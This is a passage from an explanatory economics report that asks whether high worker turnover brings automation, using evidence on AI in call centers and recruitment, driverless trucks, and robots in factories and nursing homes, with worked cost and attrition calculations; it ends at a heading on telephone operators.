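If each of the five steps goes right 95% of the time, the whole request goes right only 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). Step 4 also requires the company to have connected the AI to its order and payment systems. Without that connection, the AI can explain the refund policy but can't send the money.

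The resolution rate is the share of requests that the AI solves without a person. Companies sometimes report instead the share of requests that never reach a person, which is easier to measure but makes the AI look better. If 65 of 100 requests never reach an agent, but 15 of those customers give up or call back the next day, the resolution rate is 50%, not 65%.

Most published resolution rates for AI support systems come from the companies that sell them. Intercom reported in late 2025 that its system, Fin, had an average resolution rate of about two-thirds. It counted a request as resolved if the customer confirmed the answer or left without asking for more help, and some of the customers who left may have given up.

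Customers' reports are more independent, but the best-known ones predate most generative AI. In a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's systems should do better on both, but the gap between the two rates will probably change less than the rates themselves, because a return usually follows a rule while a dispute requires someone to decide who is right.

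ContactBabel found that 38% of US web chats involved some form of automation in 2024, up from 15% in 2019, though this includes chats in which software only greeted the customer or collected an account number.

### AI that helps agents

The best evidence on AI assistance comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who followed 5,172 agents giving technical support by chat to small US businesses. Most of the agents were in the Philippines. Some worked for the software company whose products they supported, and others for its subcontractors. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies and help pages. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

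The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the tool in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This allowed a comparison between agents who already had it and agents who were still waiting. In simplified form, the model is

chats resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × AI

where AI is 1 if the agent has the tool that month and 0 otherwise. The month term removes anything that affected everyone, such as tax season. The estimate of β was 0.30. Agents resolved 1.97 chats an hour before they got the tool, so this was a gain of 15%.

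The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30%. With the tool, agents two months into the job did as well as agents more than six months in who didn't have it. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI disrupted the work of top performers.

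A tool that mainly helps beginners is worth more to an employer who always has a lot of them. If departures are spread evenly, about 27% of agents at a center with 60% turnover have been there less than six months, compared with 12% at a center with 26% turnover. If the tool raises beginners' output by 30% and everyone else's by 10%, total output rises by about 15% at the first center and about 12.5% at the second. The low-turnover center would therefore still get most of the same benefit from buying the tool.

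The assistant may also have reduced turnover. Among agents with less than six months' experience, attrition was normally 25%, and it was about 10 percentage points lower for those with AI. Customers were also more polite to agents who had the tool and asked for a manager about a quarter less often, which could have made the job easier to bear. But the evidence on turnover is weaker than the evidence on productivity. An agent leaves only once, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't compare the same person before and after getting the tool, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay.

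If AI assistance helps new agents learn faster and stay longer, keeping each post filled costs less, which weakens the turnover argument for replacing agents altogether. Assistance can still reduce the number of agents a company needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly calculate that the company they studied could have handled the same requests with 12% fewer hours of work.

### AI that interviews new agents

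Jabarian and Henkel tested AI in job interviews, which call centers conduct largely because agents leave. Between March and June 2025, PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the outsourcing group Teleperformance, received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and a standardized test.

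Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.7% received job offers, compared with 8.7% of those interviewed by a person. Those interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. Among PSG's recruiters, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% had predicted lower retention, compared with 13% who had predicted higher. The AI covered more of the planned topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use, which probably helped borderline applicants.

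The AI interviewer led more people to start the job, but there is little sign that it reduced turnover. The 17% difference between the two groups after a month was almost the same on the first day, so people who started were about equally likely to last the month whichever interviewer they had. A month is also a short time in an industry that loses about half its workers in a year. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the extra hires were no less productive.

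Technical faults affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment ended.

The benefit of automated interviews rises in proportion to turnover. A center with 500 agents and 51% turnover has to hire 255 people a year. If one applicant in 11 gets an offer and everyone accepts, that takes about 2,800 interviews, or 700 hours a year at 15 minutes each. With 26% turnover, it takes about 360 hours. But even 700 hours is less than half of one recruiter's working year, and slower reviews would use up some of the time saved. Most of the cost of losing an agent comes from training and lost output,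 which a better interview doesn't remove.

The low offer rate also suggests that these employers weren't short of applicants, even if some who didn't get offers had dropped out. They had high turnover without much labor scarcity, and according to earlier evidence, employers have the least reason to automate under that combination.

### Companies that replaced agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most famous case. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Most of Klarna's agents worked for outsourcing companies, so this is the kind of high-turnover work the claim is about. But when the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, discussed the policy in May 2025, he talked about cost, saying that too much attention to it had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting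 people again so that customers could always reach a person. The reversal was only partial, and by late 2025 the company said the AI was doing the work of about 850 agents.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had eliminated 4,000 customer service roles. Fortune reported his reason as "I need less heads". Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so it has a reason to advertise the cut. It also said it had stopped refilling support jobs and moved hundreds of people into other work, so the figure doesn't mean 4,000 layoffs. Departures made it easier for Salesforce to shrink the team, but Benioff attributed the cut to needing fewer people rather than to trouble keeping them.

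In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 in-house jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but its union said calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologized and let the workers keep their jobs.

The bank's own figure didn't seem to justify its plan to cut 45 jobs. An agent who takes 20 calls a day handles 100 a week, so 2,000 fewer calls a week would free about 20 people. If calls were shorter, each agent could take more of them, and the reduction would free even fewer people. The bank chose to cut jobs when it had too few people for the calls it was getting, which is difficult to explain as a response to trouble keeping staff.

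### Where are call center jobs disappearing?

Call center employment is falling worldwide, but not in the Philippines. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that the global total was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call center jobs have stalled or declined since ChatGPT's launch while other office work has grown.

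The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024 and expected 5% fewer by 2034. The occupation includes people who help customers in shops and bank branches as well as call center workers.

Philippine contact centers added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Fortune puts the country's call center employment at 2 million, but that appears to be a rounded total for the whole outsourcing and IT services industry, which The Straits Times puts at 1.9 million. The industry has lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. AI is one possible reason, but clients may also be holding back because US lawmakers and regulators have proposed measures to bring call center work home. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi,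 2026) reports that the industry's export revenue is still rising while its employment growth slows, as one would expect if each worker now handles more work.

Employment in Indian call centers and similar back-office services has grown much more slowly than it used to. Reuters reported in October 2025, using figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, that the industry employed about 1.65 million people and had added fewer than 17,000 in each of the previous two years, down from 130,000 in 2022–23. India's falling unemployment rate, which Fortune cites as a sign that AI hasn't displaced workers there, would barely reflect a change in an industry this small compared with the country's workforce.

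### Did high-turnover centers automate first?

The evidence doesn't show that call centers are adopting AI because their workers keep leaving. In the mid-2000s, when automation mostly meant phone menus and call routing, outsourced and in-house centers in 17 countries used call center technology to about the same extent, despite their different turnover rates. The three well-documented cases of AI replacing call center work include both kinds of center, but three cases are too few to show which kind adopts AI first. The best test would compare the share of requests that AI resolves at in-house and outsourced centers that handle similar requests.

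The location of job losses offers some evidence. Outsourced call centers in the Philippines were still growing in 2025, when call center employment in rich countries had been falling for some time. If turnover determined where AI replaced workers first, the Philippine centers should have been among the first to shrink. Some of the difference could come from work moving from rich countries to the Philippines. But wages also differ enormously, which affects how much employers can save by using AI.

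In ContactBabel's survey, the average US web chat cost about $5.36. Intercom charged 99 cents in 2025 for each request that its AI resolved. If turnover accounts for a fifth of the cost of a chat, a center where nobody left would still pay about $4.30 per chat, more than four times the price of the AI. A center that uses the AI also has to pay to set it up and to have people handle whatever it can't resolve, but for a simple request the choice is the same with or without turnover.

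In offshore call centers, turnover could determine whether AI is cheaper than human agents. The Philippine jobs in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment paid $280 to $435 a month, or roughly $1.70 to $2.60 an hour. If an agent resolves two chats an hour, wages come to 85 cents to $1.30 per chat, close to the price of the AI. If turnover adds another 20 cents, that may be enough to make the AI cheaper. So turnover should matter most in these centers, where low wages have given companies the least reason to replace people so far. As AI gets cheaper, turnover may determine when they adopt it.

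Outsourcing contracts also separate the company that pays for turnover from the one that gains by automating. Suppose an outsourcing company bills its client $12 for each hour an agent works and spends $10 to provide it, including $1 on turnover. If AI replaces that hour of work, the outsourcing company saves $10 but loses $12 in revenue. The client saves $12 regardless of how long agents stay. The outsourcing company therefore has little reason to automate unless it can charge for results or fears losing the contract to a cheaper rival.

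According to Revelio Labs, TP (formerly Teleperformance) aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the head of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI could reduce the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. But in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the client introduced the assistant, both for its own agents and for those of its subcontractors. A forecaster who looked only at the outsourcing company's turnover would have overlooked the company that introduced the AI.

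### Why AI could reach this work early

Call centers had already recorded much of what an AI needs to learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an assistant whose developers trained it on past conversations labeled by how well they had gone, giving extra weight to those of top performers. When an experienced support agent quits, the company keeps thousands of examples of how they calmed customers down and found the fault, whereas an experienced machinist who quits takes much of that kind of knowledge with them. High turnover doesn't create this advantage, since a stable center also records its calls, and its recordings probably include more experts.

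AI is also easier to adopt in call centers because agents receive requests as text or speech and mostly respond the same way, so the AI doesn't need a gripper, a safety barrier or space in a kitchen. In the 2020 rollout, agents learned to use the assistant in a three-hour online session. Connecting an AI to a company's payment and account systems takes much more work, but the company can begin with one kind of request and send the rest to people. AT&T couldn't start as easily when it replaced telephone operators, because it also had to change telephones, numbers and billing.

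Fast-food restaurants lose workers about twice as fast as outsourced call centers, yet the share of restaurant meals cooked by robots is far smaller than the share of customer requests resolved by AI. In Gartner's survey, chatbots resolved returns at more than three times the rate of billing disputes. Turnover can't explain that gap, because the same call center agents often handle both. A company trying to predict which requests AI will take over next would learn more from its transcripts than from its resignation figures.

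## Is driver turnover bringing driverless trucks?

Driver turnover strengthens the case for driverless trucks, but much less than drivers' pay does, and less than the extra hours a truck can run without a driver. Large US long-haul carriers had replaced most of their drivers every year for about three decades before a driverless truck first carried freight on a highway.

### Which truck drivers quit?

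A truckload carrier hauls a full trailer for one customer straight to its destination. On long routes, its drivers may be away from home for weeks, and carriers usually pay them by the mile. A less-than-truckload carrier combines shipments from many customers and moves them between its own terminals, so more of its drivers have regular routes and sleep at home. Private fleets belong to companies, such as retailers, that carry their own goods.

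The usual source on turnover is the American Trucking Associations (ATA), a trade group. In 2020 its survey put turnover at about 90% a year for truckload carriers with more than $30 million in revenue, and about 70% for smaller ones. Less-than-truckload carriers lose roughly 10% to 15% of their drivers a year, and private fleets about 20%.

The 90% figure that people still quote is several years old, and turnover depends heavily on the freight market. The ATA's rate for large truckload carriers reached 136% in late 2005 and fell to 39% in early 2010, when few carriers were hiring after the recession. Freight was weak for much of the period from 2022 to 2025, so turnover may now be well below 90%. Government statistics can't confirm this because JOLTS has no separate rate for truck drivers.

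### Is there a shortage of drivers?

The ATA has long argued that the industry can't find enough drivers. It estimated the shortage at a record 80,000 in 2021 and warned that it could double by 2030. Paxton (2026) similarly argues in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that hiring is getting harder despite good wages.

The economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco disputed this in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2019), published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that drivers earned more than workers in comparable manual jobs, and that people moved into and out of truck driving in response to pay, as they do in other occupations. The market was often tight, but they saw no reason why higher pay wouldn't bring in enough drivers over time. The ATA replied that carriers get plenty of applicants but have to reject many of them for reasons such as poor driving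 records. That does limit hiring, but higher pay should also attract more qualified applicants.

Turnover can be high without a driver shortage, because a driver who quits one carrier often joins another. Suppose ten carriers have 100 drivers each. Every year, 80 drivers at each carrier move to one of the other nine, and another ten leave trucking. Each carrier has 90% turnover, but together the carriers need only 100 newcomers a year to keep all 1,000 jobs filled. If they find those newcomers, every truck has a driver except during short gaps between hires.

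Carriers may also find it cheaper to put up with turnover than to stop it. In 2000, researchers at North Dakota State University estimated that replacing a truckload driver cost about $8,200 on average, or roughly $15,000 in today's prices. At 90% turnover, that is $13,500 per job each year. A $10,000 raise that cut turnover in half would save the carrier only $6,750, so it would keep the lower wage and go on hiring, unless the raise also made its drivers safer or more productive.

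### How a driverless run works

Kodiak, a company that makes self-driving systems for trucks, plans to carry furniture for IKEA on a 292-mile route in Texas. Nordqvist (2026), in *Driverless trucks move beyond trials*, reports that the truck would drive itself for 219 of those miles, mostly on Interstate 45 between Kodiak's sites near Houston and Dallas. A run of this kind has five main steps:

1. A human driver brings the loaded trailer from the warehouse to a terminal near the highway.
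2. Workers at the terminal attach the trailer to the self-driving truck and inspect both.
3. The truck drives along local streets to the highway. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect lanes, vehicles and obstacles, and software controls the steering, speed and brakes.
4. On the highway, the truck follows a route that the company has already tested. If something goes wrong, the truck has to stop safely without help from anyone in the cab.
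5. The truck leaves the highway and parks at the second terminal, where another human driver picks up the trailer for the final delivery.

People would still drive a quarter of the IKEA route. Near Houston, driverless trucks from Kodiak's rival Aurora also drive seven miles of local streets to and from the highway, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). In spring 2026, Aurora had only just begun supervised tests of two other parts of a driver's job, stopping at weigh stations and refueling at truck stops.

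### Where the companies stand

Aurora began driverless service between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) announced a second route that October, 600 miles west from Fort Worth to El Paso. By early 2026 the company had ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to Rallies' *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles, Eyes 200 Trucks*. Nordqvist reports that Aurora's trucks had passed 500,000 driverless miles by the fall.

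Trucks described as "driverless" sometimes had people in them. One of Aurora's partners had asked for an observer in the cab, and that requirement ended only with the second generation of trucks, which entered service in mid-2026. Even then, Aurora said that roadside-assistance staff sometimes rode in a rear seat without driving or supervising.

The fleet is also still small. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that Aurora had five trucks operating in October 2025. The company aims to have 200 by the end of 2026 and more than 30,000 by 2030. If each of the 200 trucks did the work of two drivers, together they would replace 400 people in an occupation of nearly 2.1 million.

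Kodiak had trucks working in an oil field with nobody in the cab before Aurora began its highway service. According to Kodiak's *best of 2025*, the company delivered its first two driverless trucks before 2025 to Atlas Energy Solutions, which uses them in the Permian Basin of Texas. Atlas had 35 by the end of June 2026. The trucks work on private roads, according to MarketBeat.

Kodiak's highway trucks still had an observer aboard in September 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that they were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, and that Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. It hadn't yet done so on December 1, when Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*, described the highway launch as near. Kodiak has customers waiting, including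 DTL Transport, which agreed to deploy 75 Kodiak trucks (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*).

Volvo and Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving software, began carrying freight for the logistics company Warp between Dallas and Houston in October 2026, according to WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026). Companies also call trucks with a safety driver "autonomous", so the word doesn't necessarily mean the cab is empty. Volvo also works with Aurora, and those trucks are due to start running without drivers in early 2027.

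### Weather, safety and rules

Bad weather limited Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to the company's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Aurora has since approved its trucks to run in rain, fog and heavy wind. For a carrier, that approval may have mattered more than any change in the quit rate, because a truck that can't leave in the rain needs a human driver on standby. Aurora is expanding across the Sun Belt, where snow and ice are less common than farther north.

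Aurora reported in July 2026 that its system had caused no collisions in hundreds of thousands of driverless miles. This is encouraging but proves little about serious crashes. Human-driven trucks in the US are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, so a fleet that drove no better than people would almost certainly have had no fatal crashes in 500,000 miles. Aurora's count also excludes any collisions it attributes to other drivers.

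Some of the remaining obstacles are rules that assume someone is in the cab. When a truck stops at the roadside, the driver has to put out reflective warning triangles within ten minutes, which a driverless truck can't do. Aurora and Kodiak had complained that the rule held back driverless freight, according to BriefTea's *US Clears Cab Beacons for Self-Driving Trucks*. In October 2026 federal regulators gave them a five-year exemption that lets them use flashing beacons on the cab instead. An association of independent truckers questioned whether the beacons were safe (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*).

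Most states allow driverless trucks, but California only recently began allowing tests of heavy ones. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the state's motor vehicle department over the new rules, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. The federal government published a strategy in September 2026 that includes national safety standards and interstate freight corridors, according to Lockridge's *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026).

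### What would a carrier save?

A driverless truck can save a carrier money in three ways. The carrier no longer pays a driver for the highway part of the trip, it no longer has to replace drivers who quit, and it can run the truck for more hours a day.

US rules allow a truck driver to drive for up to 11 hours after ten hours off duty and require a half-hour break after eight hours of driving. At an average of 60 miles an hour, the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix take nearly 17 hours to drive. A lone driver also needs the break and the ten hours off, so the trip takes about 27 hours. A driverless truck could do it in 17 hours plus any stops for fuel and inspections.

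Aurora (2025) reported on an earnings call that its busiest truck covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month. At 60 miles an hour, that is about ten hours of driving every day. A person could legally drive that much in one day but couldn't keep it up for a month without time off. By fall 2026, Aurora's trucks were running at a rate of more than 225,000 miles a year, which the company described as more than twice a traditional truck's mileage. But carriers can already get more miles from a truck by having two drivers take turns, so the gain depends on how they use their trucks now.

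To compare the three savings, suppose a human-driven truck covers 100,000 miles a year. The driver earns $60,000, close to the national average of $59,710 that Nordqvist cites, and benefits and payroll taxes add 25%, bringing the total to $75,000. If each replacement costs $15,000, the driver costs ($75,000 + 0.9 × $15,000) ÷ 100,000 = 88.5 cents a mile at 90% turnover and 77.25 cents at 15%.

Nordqvist uses $50,000 a year as an example of a truck's fixed costs, such as financing. That comes to 50 cents a mile over 100,000 miles and 25 cents over 200,000. Aurora aims to charge carriers more than 85 cents a mile for its driving system if they buy and run the trucks themselves, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). The table uses 85 cents and leaves out fuel, tires and other costs that would be similar per mile with or without a driver.

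| Cost per mile | Driver, 90% turnover | Driver, 15% turnover | No driver, 200,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 75¢ | 75¢ | 0 |
| Replacing drivers | 13.5¢ | 2.25¢ | 0 |
| Driving system | 0 | 0 | 85¢ |
| Fixed cost of the truck | 50¢ | 50¢ | 25¢ |
| Total | $1.385 | $1.2725 | $1.10 |

Removing the driver's pay saves 75 cents a mile, running the truck twice as far saves 25 cents, and no longer replacing drivers saves 13.5 cents at the carrier with high turnover. The driverless truck is cheaper by about 28 cents a mile at that carrier and 17 cents at the one with low turnover.

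The savings would be smaller, because the carrier also has to pay for the self-driving equipment, inspections at the terminals and local drivers at each end. Turnover changes the decision only if these costs total between 17 and 28 cents a mile.

The extra miles matter a great deal. If the driverless truck covered only 100,000 miles a year, its total cost would be $1.35 a mile, below the cost at the high-turnover carrier but above that at the other carrier. More miles don't help if the trailer is empty, and a truck that runs twice as far each year may wear out sooner.

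The comparison also assumes that both carriers pay the same, but low-turnover fleets often keep their drivers by paying them more. If the second carrier paid $75,000 instead of $60,000, its total cost would rise to $1.46 a mile. It would then have a stronger financial reason to automate than the carrier that loses 90% of its drivers every year.

Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. It expects its new equipment to cost half as much as the previous generation and to last a million miles, or five years at 200,000 miles a year. A fall in the price of the system could easily affect adoption more than turnover does. A price cut of 11 cents a mile would be worth as much to a carrier as the difference between 15% and 90% turnover.

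### Did the trucks go where turnover was highest?

At first sight, driverless trucks fit the claim that automation arrives first where turnover is high. Aurora and Kodiak are focusing on long highway routes instead of local deliveries, and long-haul truckload driving has the highest turnover in the industry. Aurora's customers include the truckload carrier Werner. Another truckload carrier, Hirschbach, plans to add 500 of Aurora's trucks in 2027 and 2028 under a preliminary agreement.

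But the highway is also the easiest public road to automate. It has no crosswalks and few sharp turns, and traffic in each direction is usually separate. Long highway routes are therefore harder for people to tolerate and easier for a machine to drive. Longer distances also increase the savings from not stopping for rest. A forecaster would have chosen highways from route lengths alone, without using quit rates.

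The first Texas route is a poor example of the work that drivers quit. At 60 miles an hour, Kodiak's 219-mile trip takes less than four hours, so a driver could go from Houston to Dallas and back in a day and sleep at home. If companies had wanted to start with the worst jobs, they would have chosen trips that keep drivers away for weeks. The Dallas–Houston route has other advantages for them, including heavy freight traffic, mild winters and a state that welcomed the technology early.

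Driverless trucks also appeared elsewhere before long-haul trucking. Mining companies have used them since 2008, on sites where they control all the traffic. In 2021 the startup Gatik began running delivery trucks for Walmart with nobody behind the wheel, on a seven-mile route in Arkansas. Kodiak's oil-field trucks came next. All three had simple, fixed routes that the trucks could repeat, though hiring may have been difficult at some of these sites, particularly the remote ones.

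Comparing truckload with less-than-truckload carriers is a better test of turnover's effect. Many less-than-truckload routes run by highway between fixed terminals, often at night, which suits a driverless system at least as well as truckload work does. But driver turnover at these carriers is a small fraction of the truckload rate. If turnover has a large effect, truckload carriers should adopt driverless trucks well before less-than-truckload carriers do. The comparison is imperfect because unions are stronger at some less-than-truckload carriers and could slow adoption there.

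There are too few driverless trucks so far to tell whether driver turnover is bringing them. Aurora's partners include the large truckload carriers Werner and Schneider, but also FedEx, which has had a large less-than-truckload business. Aurora's early customers include McLane, a food distributor with its own fleet. That mix doesn't suggest that only carriers with high turnover are interested.

### Thirty years of turnover before the first driverless route

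Burks and Monaco cite ATA figures showing that turnover at large truckload carriers averaged 94% a year between 1995 and 2017. Aurora's driverless service didn't begin until 2025. Carriers had a reason to want driverless trucks all along, but no one could sell them one that worked.

Turnover hasn't tracked the technology's progress either. It peaked in 2005, when self-driving vehicles were still research projects in the desert. The ATA's estimate of the driver shortage peaked in 2021, yet Paxton describes the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed self-driving truck companies. Driverless service began in 2025, just after a long freight slump in which carriers needed fewer new drivers.

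The job has been hard to automate, though Paxton points out that it had looked easy because most of it is highway driving on a known route. A fully loaded truck at highway speed needs more than 500 feet to stop, so its sensors have to identify a stalled car or debris from far away. The system also has to handle rare events, such as a burst tire or a police officer directing traffic, with no one in the cab to take over. Companies needed many years and billions of dollars to get this far. High turnover may have helped them attract investors, who could see how much carriers spent on drivers, but investors could have seen a much larger saving in the wage bill.

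## What happens to turnover and jobs once the machines arrive?

Machines can change turnover, so firms with robots might have unusual turnover even if it didn't influence their decision to buy them. The effect seems small, and studies disagree about its direction. Turnover more clearly affects who loses out when jobs are automated. An employer that loses many workers each month can cut jobs by not replacing them, and much of the harm is then to people it would otherwise have hired.

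### Do more workers leave after robots arrive?

In *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, Dixon, Hong and Wu found that Canadian firms that invested in robots had higher employee turnover but employed more people. These firms had fewer managers and more non-managerial employees, and they were more likely to hire managers from outside, so reorganization may explain some of the turnover. Firms generally bought robots to improve quality, not to reduce labor costs, so turnover is less likely to have prompted the purchases.

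In *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023) used turnover figures from before and after 116 German factories installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They measured how much each outcome changed from three years before installation and subtracted the change at 1,962 factories without robots.

| Effect of robots | Year of installation | Year after |
|---|---|---|
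| Employment | +5% | +5% |
| Hires | +24% | +17% |
| Separations | +5% (could be chance) | +12% (weak evidence) |

The number of workers in simple manual jobs barely changed, but more of them were hired and more left. Growing demand could explain part of this pattern, since a factory with more orders may buy robots and hire people at the same time. New hires also tend to leave sooner than established workers, so extra hiring alone can raise separations.

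Three years before installation, the factories that later bought robots averaged 21 separations a year and 223 employees, a turnover of 9.4%. The others averaged 9 separations and 86 employees, or 10.5%. The future robot users were much larger but had slightly lower turnover, the opposite of what we would expect if automation arrived first where turnover was high. If robots raised separations by 12% and employment by 5%, turnover rose by about 7% (1.12 ÷ 1.05 = 1.07), from 9.4% to about 10%. An effect of that size couldn't create a strong correlation between turnover and robots, but it could hide part of a small earlier difference.

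*The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022) found a small effect in the opposite direction. The study combined surveys of workers in 16 countries from 1998 to 2017 with robot counts by industry. Workers more exposed to robots were slightly less likely to lose their jobs, and unemployed people were slightly more likely to find one. But the study counted a separation only if someone had a job one year and was unemployed the next. It did not count workers who left for a better job, whom a German factory would record as separations. Robots could therefore increase turnover at a factory without making its workers more likely to end up unemployed.

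The different definitions don't explain everything. Bachmann and colleagues also cite a study of French manufacturers by Domini and colleagues, in which separation rates were lower when firms automated. The effect of robots on turnover may depend on what the remaining jobs are like.

Workers may also leave because they expect a machine to replace them. HR Dive describes a Washington State University survey of 321 hotel workers and 308 food service workers in the US. Those who feared that robots would take people's jobs felt more stressed and less secure, and were more likely to say they intended to quit. The relationship was stronger among people who had worked with robots, including self-service kiosks. The survey measured intentions to quit, not actual departures, and people who are unhappy at work may already be more anxious about robots. Still, an employer who announces robots as a way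 to reduce turnover could temporarily increase it.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japanese nursing homes are a useful case because government subsidies influenced which of them bought robots. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied 857 homes in 2017, when 26% had at least one robot. The robots mostly assisted workers. The most common type monitored residents and alerted staff if someone got out of bed or fell. Others helped staff lift residents from bed to wheelchair.

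A nursing home may buy robots because it can't keep its staff, which would make robots look less helpful than they are. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures, Japan's regional governments, to estimate the robots' effect. A subsidy typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Prefectures planned to subsidize between zero and 1.2 robots per nursing home. Labor market conditions were similar in prefectures with and without subsidies.

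The calculation has two steps:

1. One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had robots by about 43 percentage points.
2. One more planned robot per home lowered the chance that a manager reported a problem with staff retention by about 11 points.

If the subsidies affected retention only through robots, then having robots reduced the chance that a manager reported a retention problem by 11 ÷ 0.43 = 26 percentage points. Only about a third of managers reported a problem, so a drop that large would eliminate most of these reports. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 2 to 50 points. A direct comparison of similar homes with and without robots showed almost no difference.

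Turnover among care workers was lower in homes with robots, but the difference could be chance. Robots led homes to employ 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, all of them on part-time or temporary contracts. The survey didn't record hours, so some homes may have replaced one full-time worker with two part-time ones. Temporary contracts end more often, which could raise measured turnover even if robots made the work easier.

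The results have changed between versions of the research. An earlier analysis, presented in a talk hosted by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also used the subsidies and found that robots had little effect on total staffing but increased turnover among regular care workers. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, used surveys from 2020 and 2022 and found that homes with more robots had better retention and more staff. That study followed the same homes over time but didn't use subsidies to isolate the effect of robots, so better management could explain both the retention and the staffing.

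Management seems to matter. In the 2017 data, nursing homes that said they were trying to raise wages to keep staff were about nine percentage points more likely to have robots than similar homes that didn't. Employers worried about retention may therefore buy machines and raise pay together. Robots that take over heavy lifting could help people stay, as the AI assistant for support agents may have done.

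### Cutting jobs without layoffs

Attrition means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who leave. If everyone is equally likely to leave, then

workers remaining = starting workforce × (1 − s)ᵗ

where s is the share who leave each month and t is the number of months. The time it takes to halve the workforce is

t = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − s)

For a monthly separation rate of 8%, this is −0.693 ÷ −0.083, or about 8 months.

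| Separations, % a month | Months to halve the workforce | Example with roughly this turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Fast-food restaurants |
| 3 | 23 | The US economy as a whole |
| 1.5 | 46 | Private truck fleets |

A fast-food chain could in principle halve its staff in less than a year without dismissing anyone, while a private truck fleet would need almost four years. But published separation rates include layoffs, so an employer who wants to avoid layoffs would need to count only quits, retirements and other departures it doesn't initiate. At the US quit rate of about 2% a month, halving a workforce through quits alone takes nearly three years.

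The formula also overstates how fast a workforce shrinks when most of the people leaving are recent hires. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 workers are new and leave at a rate of 32% a month, while the other 80 are established and leave at 2%. The company loses 6.4 + 1.6 = 8 workers in the first month, a separation rate of 8%. If it stops hiring, it soon has no new workers left, and the rate drops toward 2%.

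| Months after hiring stops | Workers remaining, by the formula | Workers remaining, with two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 72 | 78 |
| 8 | 51 | 69 |
| 12 | 37 | 63 |
| 23 | 15 | 50 |

The company takes 23 months to halve its workforce, not eight. Even 23 months is a slight underestimate, because some of the new workers would settle in and become less likely to leave. An employer planning to shrink by attrition therefore needs to know how long its workers have been there as well as how many leave each year.

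Departures also have to come from the jobs and sites where machines replace workers. If a machine replaces packers but the people who leave are drivers, the employer has to retrain the packers or dismiss them. A large company with many sites can move people around more easily than a small one. Amazon, for example, planned to avoid hiring hundreds of thousands of people as it automated.

High turnover therefore protects current workers from layoffs, but it also increases the number of people who miss out on a job. Suppose an employer eliminates 100 posts. At 40% annual turnover, it would have hired 40 people a year for those posts, or 400 over ten years, compared with only 100 at 10% turnover. Each of the 400 would have held the job for less time, but even a short job can give someone starting out experience and a reference.

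### What happened to the telephone operators

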